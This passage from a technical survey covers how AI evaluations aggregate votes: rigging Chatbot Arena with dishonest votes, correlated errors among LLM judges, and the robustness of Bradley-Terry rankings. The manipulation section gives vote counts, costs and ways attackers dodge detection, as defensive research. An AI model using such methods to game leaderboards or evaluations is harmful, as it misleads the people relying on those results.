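Another test used the rankings that 5,000 people gave to ten kinds of sushi, with simulated bad voters added. The Byzantine algorithm had lower error in most cases, but it improved the order only slightly because several kinds had almost equal scores. The reference scores came from running Rank Centrality on the clean data, which favoured that method.

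An evaluator who hires raters can use this design, because the evaluator decides who compares what. A public leaderboard can't expect a casual visitor to compare one model with 100 others. It also can't assume that most raters are honest if one person can easily open thousands of accounts.

### Defending a public leaderboard

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many dishonest votes would change Chatbot Arena's ranking. The researchers worked with Chatbot Arena's developers and ran their experiments in an offline copy built from about 1.7 million real votes. At the time, the developers knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard.

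About a thousand votes were often enough to change a model's rank. Moving a Gemini 1.5 Pro model from second place to first took 696 votes, about 0.04% of the total, but lowering GPT-4o from third to fourth took 3,125. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took 3,127. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer votes, and LLaMA-13B rose four places with 381.

An attacker also has to wait for the target model to appear. Those 696 votes required about 45,000 interactions with the site, most of which ended without a vote. That much activity gives the platform something to detect and a way to raise the cost. If an attack needs $N$ actions and each account can perform at most $m$ of them, then

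$$\text{cost} = \lceil N/m \rceil\, c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{setup}}.$$

Without defences, one account is enough and each action is almost free, so the researchers put the whole cost at about $440 for preparation.

Requiring visitors to log in with an email address, phone number or social media account raises $c_{\text{account}}$. This is no burden for most honest visitors, though some may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. A rate limit lowers $m$. At 50 actions per account, for example, 45,000 interactions would take 900 accounts. A CAPTCHA on each vote raises $c_{\text{action}}$. Rejecting or down-weighting repeated prompts also raises it, and the researchers estimated that this would cost an attacker about $2.20 per action. If that applied to all 45,000 interactions, the cost would rise to about $99,000.

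Another test flags suspicious users by their voting records. It uses past votes to estimate how likely an honest user is to make each choice, multiplies these probabilities over a user's record, and compares the result with simulated honest records. It flags a user whose record is less likely than 99% of the simulated ones. The test detected simulated attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking in such cases.

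To catch attackers who imitate its published ranking, a platform can publish slightly altered scores. The attackers then copy the errors, which the platform can look for because it knows the true scores. More noise makes detection easier but the public ranking less accurate.

When attackers are rare, a test with a 1% false alarm rate can flag far more honest people than attackers. If 100,000 honest people and 100 attackers vote, the test will flag about 1,000 honest people. Even if it catches every attacker, only about 9% of the people it flags are dishonest. Many of the others may simply have unusual tastes.

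When the study appeared, Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and was adding login and reCAPTCHA. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), a filter added that September removes votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". Its stated aim was to exclude people who vote arbitrarily, but it might also catch some organised manipulation.

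The platform also corrects for some biases that many voters share. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two that appeared in May in votes from a new type of session. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models gained an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry fit. The position term can work because each model appears on both sides.

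Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force since April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard. The 2025 simulations suggest the rank of a model with so few votes would be among the easiest to move. The policy doesn't mention login, CAPTCHAs or any other defence against fraudulent votes. Anyone can rerun the ranking with Arena's open-source code, but only on the fraction of votes Arena releases.

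## When graders make the same mistakes

Weighting graders by reliability helps when some are better than others, but it can't do much when they all make the same mistakes. Suppose nine graders label responses as safe or unsafe, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{9-k} \approx 0.98.$$

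Now suppose that all nine graders mislabel the same one response in ten and err independently on the rest, with each grader still right 80% of the time overall. The majority is then right only 90% of the time.

### Nine graders with about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far real panels fall short of independence. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, labelled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a grader reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a grader's answer as correct if it matched the most common human label.

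For each pair of graders, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, scoring each answer 1 if wrong and 0 if right. The average correlation $\rho$ on MNLI was 0.391. A formula that Leslie Kish published in 1965 for survey samples converts this into an effective number of votes. As Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out, if $n$ graders have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average error is

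$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\rho\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

For Kohli's panel,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18.$$

The average of these nine graders is therefore about as noisy as the average of two independent ones. If the correlation stays the same, adding graders cannot raise the effective number of votes above $1/\rho$, which is about 2.6. Five graders already provide 1.96 effective votes on average.

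Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, where a grader picks the better of two responses and each pair has a fixed correct answer. All rows except the first give the percentage of items answered correctly.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Independent graders (simulated) | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
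| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single grader | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |

Kohli simulated panels by estimating how often each grader makes each kind of mistake on easy, medium and hard items, then drawing the nine votes independently. The real panel was 22 points less accurate than the simulated one on MNLI. Dawid-Skene estimation and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap on any dataset, even though the accuracy weights were calculated from the correct answers. The best single grader clearly beat the majority vote on three of the four datasets, but an evaluator would also need correct answers to identify that grader.

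All nine graders were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong answer. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one item. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Unanimity is therefore useful evidence, but far weaker than it would be with independent graders, whose unanimous answers would nearly all be right. On some requests, the safety graders that Schwinn and colleagues tested were nearly unanimous and usually wrong.

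The effective number of votes measures how much the average vote varies, not how often the majority is right, so a panel with few effective votes can still be more accurate than its members. In the example where one response in ten fools every grader, the correlation between errors is 0.44, which gives 1.98 effective votes, but the panel is right 90% of the time while its members are right only 80% of the time. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling product data, 21 grader configurations provided only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed every one of them. That result may be unusual, since *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tested panels of three models on three question-answering benchmarks and found that the majority beat the best member in between 0.6% and 10% of panels.

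### How many of the shared errors are errors

Language inference differs greatly from safety grading, and a human majority is an imperfect standard for it. Of the 51 items that all nine graders got wrong, 36 were in the third of the data where people disagreed most. On 22 of them, no label had the support of half the human raters. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

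In Kohli's human comparison, ten labels drawn at random for each item gave only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, even though the draws were independent for any given item. Contested items cause this loss because all labelers are more likely to differ from the majority on them. By the Kish formula, these figures correspond to correlations of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 between the models. Ambiguity therefore probably explains part of the models' correlation but not most of it. The RewardBench result supports this, because the panel still had only two effective votes there even though the correct answers don't depend on a vote.

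The closest test to safety labelling is *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026), in which 32 models labelled 1,000 news-site comments as toxic or not. The reference was at least 50 human ratings per comment. The panel of models had 1.68 effective votes. It estimated the share of people who would call each comment toxic about as well as one or two randomly chosen people did. The researchers deliberately included many contested comments, so the figures could be better for clear-cut cases.

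### Different developers, similar mistakes

Choosing graders from different companies may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors covered here, examined more than 350 models that answered multiple-choice questions or rated job applicants. When two models on the Helm leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

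Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. On Helm, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. More accurate models may have learned the same misconceptions. They may also make fewer random errors, so their remaining errors would mostly be on questions with one very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. Agreement on such questions would easily exceed what random guessing predicts.

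Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others, counting an answer as right if it matched the grader's own. The graders overrated less accurate models, because a shared mistake counted as a correct answer. They underrated more accurate models, which lost credit whenever they were right and the grader was wrong. Both effects make it harder to see how much two models differ in accuracy.

Mixing families reduces the correlation, but this does less for a panel than one might expect. If two graders wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they both accept a share

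$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With both error rates at 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces shared errors to 6.8%.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found much the same in 15 open models, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the activations another way, shared errors were slightly more common across families than within them. Kohli's most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), also came from different companies.

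Asking the graders to reason step by step before answering didn't help either. When Kohli tried it, the effective number of votes on MNLI fell from 2.18 to 1.94. Changing the prompt's wording or the order of the labels made almost no difference.

### Why consistency checks miss a shared error

Nine graders report the margin for every pair of the four responses from the earlier example, whose true harmfulness is 3, 2, 1 and 0. Response A opens with an apology, which leads eight of the graders to underrate its harmfulness by 4 but doesn't affect the ninth.

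| Comparison | Eight graders | Ninth grader (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| A − B | −3 | 1 |
| A − C | −2 | 2 |
| A − D | −1 | 3 |
| B − C | 1 | 1 |
| B − D | 2 | 2 |
| C − D | 1 | 1 |

Each grader's margins add up to zero around every loop, so no grader has produced an inconsistent cycle. The majority's margins don't form one either. The eight graders agree perfectly on the scores −1, 2, 1 and 0, which make the most harmful response look the safest.

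The only contradictions in the data are between the ninth grader and the others. On comparisons involving A, the least-squares residuals are 3.6 for the ninth grader's three labels and 0.4 for the other graders' labels. Huber-LASSO and trimming would therefore flag the three correct labels first. Least absolute error would return the majority's scores and treat the same three labels as errors. A method that estimates grader reliability would give the ninth grader less weight, even on comparisons that the bias doesn't affect.

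These methods assume that corrupted labels are rare, but 24 of the 54 labels here are wrong, including eight-ninths of the labels that compare A with another response. If only four of the nine graders had the bias, least absolute error would recover the true scores and flag the corrupted labels, but with five it fails. The result depends on whether most graders share the bias, and the comparisons alone aren't enough to determine that.

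Gorbett and colleagues prove a similar limit for true/false claims. They ask each model about two opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must have made a shared mistake, and we can count it without knowing the answer. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as correct ones. On three of their datasets, after they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. Without labels or further assumptions, no statistic can guarantee a higher count.

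Disagreement between graders has the same blind spot. Afrin and Shihab write each grader's error as a shared part $c$ plus an individual part $u_j$. If the parts are independent, then

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\text{Var}(u),$$

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the graders' scores from their mean. The shared part doesn't appear in this formula, so a panel can have low disagreement and a large error. One example may be the verbosity ratings in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). The model graders' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with response length, and people's ratings of the same responses only 0.44.

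Selecting the responses that the panel rates highest makes the shared error more damaging, because it tends to favor responses that benefit from the graders' common bias. If someone generates $K$ responses and keeps the one with the best average score, Afrin and Shihab's bound on how far the panel overrates it grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log K}$.

### Separating quality from shared bias

Zhao, Shin and colleagues try to remove shared biases by modelling them. Their method, *CARE* (2026), assumes that graders' scores depend on a response's true quality and on a few hidden confounders, such as a preference for long answers. Some pairs of graders may also be linked directly, for instance because one model is a version of the other.

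The method starts from the inverse of the graders' covariance matrix, $\Theta$. An entry of this matrix is zero if two graders' scores are unrelated once all the others are known. Hidden factors fill in the whole matrix, because they connect graders that have no direct link. CARE therefore looks for two matrices such that $\Theta \approx S - L$, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2}\|\Theta - (S-L)\|_F^2 + \gamma\bigl(\|S\|_1 + \tau\|L\|_*\bigr).$$

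The first term measures how badly the two matrices fit. As in the LASSO, the penalty $\|S\|_1$ keeps most entries of $S$ at zero, so $S$ contains the direct links. The penalty $\|L\|_*$, the sum of singular values, favours a low-rank matrix, so $L$ contains the few hidden factors. CURATRON also separates a low-rank part from a sparse one, but it treats the sparse part as corruption, whereas in CARE the low-rank part contains both the bias and the quality.

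The next step depends on the type of label. For numerical scores, CARE-SVD takes the main directions of $L$ as the hidden factors, selects one as quality and weights the graders accordingly. For yes/no labels and preferences, CARE-Tensor uses $S$ to divide the graders into three groups with no strong direct links between them. The way the three groups' scores vary together is enough to estimate the average scores for each combination of quality (high or low) and bias (present or absent). Bayes' rule then converts these averages into a probability that a given response is good.

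Zhao and colleagues tested both versions on 12 benchmarks with panels of 11 to 20 small open models. The largest reported reduction in error was 26.8%, for scores on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chatbot responses. The average error there fell from 0.851 under majority vote to 0.623. Majority vote is a weak baseline for numerical scores, and the reduction is about 8% compared with the best alternative, which had an error of 0.680. The table gives percentage accuracy on the six benchmarks with yes/no labels or preferences.

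| Benchmark | Majority vote | Best other method | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (toxicity) | 69.1 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU-SAFER (safer response) | 69.8 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| PKU-BETTER (better response) | 70.1 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| SHP (forum replies) | 62.6 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summaries | 60.0 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

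CARE-Tensor, the version designed for such labels, beat every alternative on five of the six. On the sixth, PKU-SAFER, it did slightly worse than MACE, an older method for finding raters who label carelessly. PKU-SAFER is the only one of the six where the task is to pick the safer of two responses.

CARE also reduced the effect of some deliberate manipulations. Adding only a fake citation to a response moved the panel's score by 0.23 points on a ten-point scale with CARE, compared with 0.33 with a plain average. In another test, graders judged answers that consisted only of a meaningless phrase or symbol. When the answer was a single semicolon, majority voting accepted it 44% of the time and CARE-Tensor never did. When the answer was "Solution", majority voting accepted it 56% of the time and CARE-Tensor 37%, so some of the shared error remained.

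### When the strongest shared factor is the bias

The decomposition doesn't identify which hidden factor is quality, so CARE needs a rule for choosing one. By default, it chooses the factor that causes the most shared variation in the scores. This is reasonable if graders mostly respond to quality and their biases are weaker or affect only some of them. If a common bias is stronger than quality, the rule selects the bias and corrects the scores in the wrong direction.

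When a bias affects every grader equally, CARE can't separate it from true safety. Suppose each grader's score is $q + c$ plus that grader's own noise, where $q$ is safety and $c$ is a bonus for apologising. As in Chew and colleagues' formula, only the sum of $q$ and $c$ affects the labels, so CARE finds one shared factor that combines them. If $q$ and $c$ are independent and the standard deviation of $c$ is 1.5 times that of $q$, this factor has a correlation of only 0.55 with true safety. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) describes a bias of this kind as "silently credited as quality".

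The guarantee for CARE-SVD doesn't cover this case or many milder ones. It requires the factors to affect the graders in orthogonal patterns, so for any two factors, the products of their effects on each grader must sum to zero across graders. If higher quality raises every grader's score, a bias can meet this requirement only by raising some graders' scores and lowering others'. The proof allows only small departures from orthogonality, and a preference that most graders share, like the one for apologies, is too large a departure.

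Zhao and colleagues suggest two alternatives for cases where the default rule may fail. One is to choose the factor that affects graders most evenly, but this would also favour a bias they all share. The other is to have people rate a small set of responses, called anchors, and use them to identify the quality factor. A few anchors could correct a wrong choice between two well-separated factors, but they couldn't separate quality from a bias that the decomposition has merged with it.

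Anchors also need to be free of the graders' bias. CARE treats them as correct, so if the people who rated them also like apologies, the bias factor may match their ratings better than the quality factor does. Sunkavalli shows that two sets of anchors and at least two graders are enough to estimate this contamination if the errors have only one common source. Both real panels in that study, one of people and one of models, failed a check of this assumption.

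### What better aggregation can do

Kohli concludes that the problem is in the graders and that no way of combining their votes can solve it, while Zhao and colleagues report large gains from combining votes better. The two studies measure success differently. Closing 11% of Kohli's largest gap would add about 2.4 points of accuracy, while CARE-Tensor's gains over majority vote ranged from 3 to 21 points. The graders differed too. Kohli's were mostly large commercial or open models, and CARE's had at most 14 billion parameters. Smaller models may have cruder biases that differ more in strength, which would leave more for an algorithm to correct.

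Kohli's argument goes too far when it says that no weighting can extract a third vote from about 2.2 effective ones. The Kish formula describes an average with equal weights, and other weights can do much better. Suppose one grader's score is $q + c$ and another's is $q + 2c$. Their errors are perfectly correlated, but

$$2(q+c) - (q+2c) = q,$$

so subtracting the second score from twice the first removes the bias completely. This works because the second grader is more biased than the first.

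In practice, an evaluator has to learn those weights from the scores. The same two scores could come from an unbiased first grader if true quality were $q + c$, and in that case the correction would remove real quality. Afrin and Shihab prove that an evaluator can't resolve this ambiguity without outside evidence or further assumptions. CARE assumes that quality and bias are independent, which rules out the explanation that the first grader is unbiased. This assumption is doubtful for apologies, because apologies and safe responses tend to occur together.

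Kohli didn't test CARE but did try weights based on the correlations between graders. These closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but scored 2.5 points below a simple majority on AlphaNLI. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a more flexible method, which estimates how strongly each pair of graders tends to vote together, separately for toxic and harmless comments. With six graders and no true labels for training, it classified 79% of comments correctly, compared with 72% for a weighted majority and 69% for a simple one.

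The gain is possible because the pattern of agreement can itself contain information. Balasubramanian and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which each grader's vote is a coin flip whatever the true label. When the true label is one of the two, the votes split about evenly, and when it is the other, most graders vote the same way, though the majority may be for either label. A method that models this dependence can identify the true label almost every time, while one that assumes independence gets no information from these votes, however many graders there are.

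These results suggest that better aggregation is worth trying on a safety panel, especially if the graders differ in how strongly they respond to features such as apologies. The results give little reason to expect aggregation to fix a bias that affects every grader about equally. To correct that bias, the evaluator needs labels from a source without it.

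## How the choice of comparisons limits detection

Even when graders' errors are independent, consistency checks cannot detect some wrong comparisons. They detect an error only if other comparisons contradict it, and whether any do depends on which pairs the evaluator chose to compare.

### How real designs differ from random pairing

Standard theory assumes that pairs are chosen independently of the items' quality. Fang and colleagues warn that choice and quality may be connected in real data, and leaderboard operators have good reasons to connect them. They may show a new model more often than an established one to get a usable score quickly. They may also favour pairs with close scores, because one-sided matches give little information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one comparison gives $p(1-p)$ of information about the gap between two log scores, where $p$ is the first item's chance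 of winning. This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 for a match that one side wins 99% of the time.

Pairing only closely ranked models makes flipped labels harder to tell from honest upsets and leaves distant parts of the ranking barely connected. Suppose an evaluator ranks 100 models and compares each one only with the four above it and the four below it. Of the 390 compared pairs, just 10 link the top half of the ranking to the bottom half. If the evaluator had drawn 390 pairs at random, about 197 would link the halves. Honest pairs must outnumber corrupted ones across every division of the models into two groups, so an attacker could make the gap between the halves impossible to recover by rewriting 5 pairs instead of about 99.

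On an arena where visitors write their own prompts, each pair of responses usually gets only one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt, so there is no second vote to check it against. Preference datasets mostly compare two responses to the same prompt, so the comparison graph of individual responses splits into a separate piece for each prompt. An evaluator who wants one harmfulness scale for all the responses has to add comparisons between responses to different prompts, and may add only a few.

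### A comparison that no loop can check

In the extreme case, a single comparison joins two groups. Suppose responses A, B and C answer prompts about weapons, and D, E and F answer prompts about self-harm. The true harmfulness scores of A through F are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Raters compare every pair within each group, plus C with D. All seven margins are correct until someone changes C − D from 1 to −5.

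The margins now exactly fit the scores 5, 4, 3, 8, 7 and 6, which make F, the least harmful response, appear more harmful than A. No loop contains C − D because it is the only link between the two groups, and a loop would need a second link to return.

Least squares can't expose the change either. In a least-squares fit, the residuals on each item's comparisons sum to zero when counted from that item's side. If we add these sums for A, B and C, each comparison within the group appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving only the residual on C − D. That residual is therefore zero whatever margin is reported. A Bradley-Terry fit has the same limitation because it matches each item's expected wins to its actual wins, so it always reproduces the observed win rate on a comparison that is the only link between two groups.

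Adding correct comparisons between the groups changes this. The table gives the size of the least-squares residuals.

| Links between the groups | Residual on C − D | Largest other residual |
|---|---|---|
| C–D | 0 | 0 |
| C–D and A–F | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| C–D, A–F and B–E | 2.4 | 1.2 |

With two links, the data are visibly inconsistent, but both links seem equally likely to be wrong. A third link is needed to show that C − D is the wrong one. The GIF and YouTube datasets that Agarwal and colleagues left out have cuts this weak.

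### Two votes that changed the leader

A comparison can also have a large effect in a well-connected graph if the top items are almost tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 human votes, removing two (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

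Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the method estimates each vote's influence from a single fit. Suppose the question is whether model $i$ stays ahead of model $j$, and consider a vote between models $a$ and $b$. Let $y$ be 1 if $a$ won and 0 if it lost, and let $p$ be the fitted probability that $a$ wins. To a first approximation, dropping the vote changes the gap between $i$ and $j$ by

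$$-(y-p)\,h,$$

where $h$ depends on the comparison graph and measures how strongly evidence about $a$ and $b$ affects the gap between $i$ and $j$. The most influential votes therefore tend to be upsets. If a model had a 95% chance of winning, a loss counts 19 times as much as a win.

The method ranks the votes by this estimate, drops the most influential ones and refits the model to see whether the order changes. It starts with the closest pairs of models on either side of the cutoff and stops at the first reversal. On about 50,000 votes, this takes less than three minutes on a personal computer. Every reversal it reports is real, because the refit is exact. But the method can miss reversals, so finding none doesn't prove that a ranking is stable.

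Huang and colleagues applied the check to several arenas and, for comparison, to two sports. The table shows how many results they had to remove to change the leader.

| Dataset | Who judged | Results removed | Total | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model grader | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
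| Vision Arena | People | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Model grader | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 | 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench's rankings were much more robust to removing votes than those of the crowdsourced arenas. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because MT-bench uses expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions, whereas arena visitors often ask for poems or film recommendations, where taste matters more. Expert raters can't be the whole explanation, because MT-bench was also fairly robust with a model grader. It also compares only six models, so the leaders may be further apart. Removing 92 human votes from MT-bench replaced GPT-4 with Claude-v1 in first place, while the two leaders in the Chatbot Arena data were versions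 of the same model.

The percentages also make small datasets look harder to change than they are. In the tennis data, 2.2% is only six matches. Changing MT-bench with a model grader took fewer votes than changing Search Arena.

Whether human or model-graded rankings were more fragile varied by dataset and cutoff. On Chatbot Arena, it took fewer human votes than model-graded ones to change the top 1, 5, 10 or 20 models, but more to change the top 3. On MT-bench, the model-graded rankings were more fragile at every cutoff tested.

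### A fragile ranking is not necessarily corrupted

In both of the influential Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to a much weaker model, once to Vicuna-13b (ranked 43rd) and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). GPT-5.1 reviewed the votes and judged that both differed from what a typical user would prefer. They could be careless clicks, but nothing shows that they were wrong. Among tens of thousands of votes, some users sincerely prefer the weaker model's answer.

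This kind of fragility mostly means that the leaders are nearly tied. Suppose two models each have 5,000 votes and win about half of them. The standard error of the difference between their win rates is one percentage point, or about 50 wins. Dropping two of a model's losses raises its win rate by only 0.02 percentage points. If that reverses the order, the gap was far smaller than sampling noise, and the evaluator should report a tie even if every vote is honest.

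A ranking may be corrupted even if removing a handful of comparisons doesn't change it. A strong bias, such as GPT-4 Turbo's preference for apologies, or a successful vote-rigging campaign can create a lead too large to reverse that way.

The check is most useful for deciding which votes to reread. The evaluator should reread the most influential votes, since one of them may decide the ranking, whereas a vote that merely fits the data badly may have no effect on it. These should include both votes that helped a model and votes that hurt it. Deleting only the votes that hurt a model would favour that model even if all the deleted votes were careless, because the careless votes that helped it would remain.

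### Extra comparisons in the wrong places

Some ranking methods do worse when extra honest comparisons are unevenly spread across opponents. For example, a model might win 90% of 50 comparisons against weak opponents and 50% of 50 against strong ones, or 70% overall. A slightly worse rival with the same number of each wins 86% against weak opponents and 40% against strong ones, or 63% overall. If the better model then gets 300 more honest comparisons, all against strong opponents, and still wins half of them, its overall win rate falls to 55%, and a ranking by win rate puts it below the rival. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this mistake because it accounts for each opponent's strength.

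Uneven designs still cause problems for the theory of Bradley-Terry fits. *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies the worst case, in which an evaluator draws pairs at random and an adversary who sees the resulting graph adds any further pairs. The adversary is "monotone" because it can only add comparisons, and all the outcomes are uncorrupted. In related problems, such as filling in the missing entries of a matrix, such additions can make standard methods fail badly.

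The trouble comes from a loss of balance in the graph, which its spectral gap helps to measure:

$$\lambda_2 = \min_{v}\ \sum_{(i,j)} c_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2, \qquad \sum_i v_i = 0,\quad \sum_i v_i^2 = 1,$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between items $i$ and $j$, or their total weight. The spectral gap is small when few comparisons join two large groups. If $C$ comparisons join two equal halves of $n$ items, $\lambda_2$ is at most $4C/n$, however many comparisons there are within each half. Adding comparisons never lowers $\lambda_2$, but it can make some items' totals enormous while $\lambda_2$ stays about the same, and the older proofs need the two to be similar in size.

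Yang and colleagues restore the balance by weighting the comparisons before fitting the model. If the original design compared each pair with probability $p$, their algorithm searches for the weights that make $\lambda_2$ as large as possible, with no pair weighted above 1 and no item's weights adding up to more than $2np$. One solution would be to give the original pairs a weight of 1 and the added pairs a weight of 0. The algorithm can't identify the added pairs, but any weights with a similar $\lambda_2$ work about as well. The weights depend only on which pairs raters compared, not on the outcomes.

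With $L$ honest outcomes for each pair, the weighted fit almost always estimates every log score to within a constant times

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{npL}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the highest score to the lowest. The guarantee requires $npL$ to be at least a large multiple of $\kappa^4(\log n)^3$. For identifying the top items, the number of comparisons needed is within a factor of about $(\log n)^2$ of the minimum for any method. The formula counts only the original comparisons, so the added ones do no harm but earn no credit.

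This work doesn't show that the weights are necessary. Its simulation used 200 items and added every missing pair within two groups of about 67. It compared the weighted fit on this uneven graph with an ordinary fit on the original random graph, but didn't run the ordinary fit on the uneven graph. The work also proves that an ordinary fit achieves the same error rate in one kind of clustered design, but leaves open whether it does so in general.

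The weights also don't protect against corruption. They reduce the influence of dense groups of comparisons, so the few comparisons that link the groups count for relatively more. If those few are corrupted, weighting could increase the damage.

### What the newest theory requires

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, largely answer the question about ordinary fits. Their theory, published in October 2026, bounds the error in the estimated gap between any two items. If the range of true scores is limited, the error is at most a constant times

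$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}.$$

Here $R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance between items $i$ and $j$, which is the resistance the whole network would have between them if each comparison were a wire with the same resistance. It falls as more short routes connect the two items. In a well-connected graph with at most one comparison per pair, it is roughly $1/d_i + 1/d_j$, where $d_i$ is the number of comparisons that include item $i$.

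The errors shrink to zero if $\lambda_2$ grows faster than $(\log n)^2$. In a random design where some pairs are more likely to be compared than others, this holds if $n$ times the smallest pair probability grows faster than $(\log n)^2$. The other pairs can be compared any number of times. In Yang and colleagues' setting, this bound gives the ordinary fit the same error rate as the weighted one, under essentially the same condition on $npL$.

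Even the minimum requires many comparisons. With 100 items, $(\log n)^2$ is about 21, so as a rough guide each pair should have well over a 21% chance of being compared, far more than is needed to connect a random graph. The earlier design, which compared each of 100 models with its eight neighbours, has a $\lambda_2$ of at most about 0.03. Raising that to 21 would mean repeating each of the design's comparisons about 700 times.

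Han and colleagues also assume that the outcomes are honest and independent once the design is fixed. A leaderboard that chooses each new pair from the current scores violates the independence assumption, because earlier outcomes affect the design.

Even when the scores are accurate, the confidence intervals can be wrong for items that are compared often. One simulation with 8,192 items raised the comparison probability for 20 of them from under 1% to 80%. The average error in the gaps between those items' scores fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but their 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap much less than 95% of the time. Intervals for other pairs still contained the true gap close to 95% of the time.

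A small bias explains the failure. In one design that Han and colleagues analyse, raters compare each of two special items $L$ times with each of the other $n-2$ items. The estimated gap between the two has a standard deviation of about $3/\sqrt{(n-2)L}$, but it is also too large by about $3/(4L)$. Adding items reduces the random error but not the bias. With 2,048 items and $L=100$, the bias is slightly larger than the standard deviation, so a 95% interval would contain the true gap only about 80% of the time. A leaderboard that shows a few models far more often than the rest could therefore report misleadingly narrow error bars for them.

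### Choosing pairs to strengthen the graph

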